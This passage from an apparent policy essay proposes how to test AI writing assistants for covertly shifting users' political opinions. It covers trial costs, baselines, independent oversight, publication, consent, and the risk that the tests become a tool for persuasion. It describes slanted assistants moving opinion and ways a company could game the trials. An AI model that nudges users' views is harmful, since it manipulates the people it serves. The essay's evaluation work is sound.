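| Detect a shift of 0.2 | 392 | $1,760 | $35,300 |
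| Detect a shift of 0.05 | 6,272 | $28,200 | $564,000 |
| Show that any shift is below 0.1 | 1,700 | $7,650 | $153,000 |
| The same, with an earlier survey | 600 | $3,300 | $66,000 |

The $1,760 trial is the cheapest, but it is a poor basis for a release decision, because it could easily miss a shift half as large as the one in the social media experiment.

The last row is the best value. Its cost includes $0.25 per person for a one-minute survey beforehand, at the same hourly rate, and assumes that a quarter of the people surveyed don't come back. If people's opinions were less stable than the assumed correlation of 0.8 implies, the trial would need more participants.

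A company that sells its product abroad would have to pay more for testing. Akbulut and colleagues compared results in India with those in Britain and the United States and found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons. An American trial may therefore be a poor predictor of results in India. Running the $66,000 version in three countries would cost about $200,000 at American pay rates.

Testing twenty issues would require 36,000 participants in one country. Google used 10,101 in its nine studies of a single model, and the largest chatbot persuasion study had nearly 77,000, so recruiting that many people seems feasible. Staff salaries would probably cost more than paying the participants, particularly for the first test, when someone has to build the editor and write the survey.

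### Choosing the baseline

Comparing a new version with the previous one tells a company whether its latest change increased the shift in users' opinions, but it can hide a gradual drift. If each release shifted opinion 0.03 further than the one before, every release would probably pass, but after ten releases the assistant would be shifting opinion 0.3 further than the original version did.

People who write alone provide a fixed baseline, but comparing assistant users with them also includes the effect of having any help. An assistant might lead people to write longer posts and think harder about the issue, which might change their opinions. This baseline may also become less realistic as more people get used to writing with AI.

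Comparing the assistant with a balanced one, which offers equally good suggestions for both sides, would isolate the effect of the slant. But somebody would have to decide which arguments were equally good, which brings back the disagreement about neutrality. On some subjects, balance would be a distortion. An assistant that offered one suggestion accepting that the climate is warming and another denying it would probably move some people away from the evidence.

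The group writing alone is the best main comparison for a release decision because it measures the change that users would experience. A second comparison with the previous version is useful for showing whether the latest update caused the shift. A company could reserve the balanced assistant for diagnosing a failure or for testing a new product that has no previous version.

### Who should run the tests

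A company can run the automated audit itself, because outsiders can repeat it after release and catch a false result. The trial with people is harder to check. A company that wanted to pass could choose issues on which opinions rarely move, or recruit too few people to detect a shift, and then report that it found none.

An independent team should choose the issues and register its analysis plan before the trial begins. It could draw issues at random from a public list, such as the one in *IssueBench*, and add some that are currently in the news. The company would pay for the trial and give the team access to the unreleased product through an ordinary editor, but not to the model itself.

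Government institutes could do this work. Three of the four researchers on Röttger and colleagues' study of writing assistants belong to Britain's AI Security Institute. The team preregistered all five experiments, and the institute and Bocconi University both reviewed the ethics. Google's manipulation studies are closer to self-regulation, because an internal Google DeepMind ethics committee supervised them, though independent academics chaired it.

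Voluntary arrangements can collapse. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a report that every platform had withdrawn from a European commitment to fund an independent body that would give researchers access to data. Governments will probably have to require independent trials if they want them to continue when a result is embarrassing.

### What to publish

The company should publish the result for every issue, including unresolved ones, with the number of participants and the confidence interval. Without those details, readers can't tell whether the product barely shifts opinion or the trial was too small to detect a shift. The company should also publish the exact wording of the questions and the date and version of the product, because a later change to its instructions could make the result obsolete.

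Publishing a table of results would also show propagandists which subjects people are easiest to influence on. Jakesch and colleagues compare themselves to security researchers who find a software flaw, since disclosing it helps attackers but also leads people to fix it. They decided to publish. A company could reasonably publish its overall results too, but withhold a breakdown of which kinds of people shifted most, because the breakdown would help propagandists more than the public.

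### Consent and debriefing

The Cornell researchers had to conceal that they had slanted the assistant. A company testing its ordinary product has less to conceal because it hasn't added a slant. It can tell participants that they will try writing software and answer questions about public issues, but it would still have to wait until after the last survey to say that it was measuring influence.

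Participants should then learn what the trial was for and, once the results are in, what it found. In Jakesch and colleagues' debriefing, people typically spent 109 seconds reading about the experiment and its results, and received a link to a nonpartisan summary of the arguments about social media. Of the 1,469 people who completed it, 839 left comments, which the researchers describe as exceptionally positive. But people who resented the experiment may have been less likely to come back for the debriefing. At $0.50 per participant, a debriefing like this would add a third to what a trial pays for writing.

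Google's researchers showed participants a video and required them to pass a quiz about the study. This makes people more likely to understand what happened, but may not restore their earlier opinions. In the second 2026 Cornell experiment, telling people about the bias afterwards didn't measurably reduce the shift. Researchers should therefore avoid issues that their participants are about to vote on.

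Consent is more complicated for the holdout group. Random assignment adds little risk, because the group's members only go without a feature and everyone else gets a product the company was going to release anyway. The surveys are more intrusive, because the company would link its customers' political opinions to what they wrote about. The company should invite users to join the research and study only those who agree, even though they may not be typical of all users. It should never give customers a deliberately slanted version to measure the effect.

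### Could the tests teach a company to persuade?

A company that can measure a shift in opinion can also look for ways to increase it. Jakesch and colleagues worry that companies will sell this kind of influence, much as search engines and social networks sell advertising. A company would learn little about how to increase the shift from a single trial of a finished product, and much more from testing fifty versions and keeping the one that moved people furthest in a profitable direction.

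The rules for testing should limit how many versions a company can try. The independent team could keep participants' individual answers and give the product's designers only the overall result for each issue. The company could also promise not to train models on the answers, and to use them in choosing between versions only to reject one that failed. An outside auditor would need access to the company's training records to check that promise.

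These limits wouldn't stop a company that had already decided to manipulate its customers. Jakesch and colleagues' data and Google's test materials are public, so such a company could run its own experiments without calling them safety tests. The limits would do more to restrain a company that started with good intentions. After several years of holdout surveys, it would know which versions of its assistant had moved customers' opinions and in which direction, and an advertiser or a political campaign might offer to buy that knowledge.
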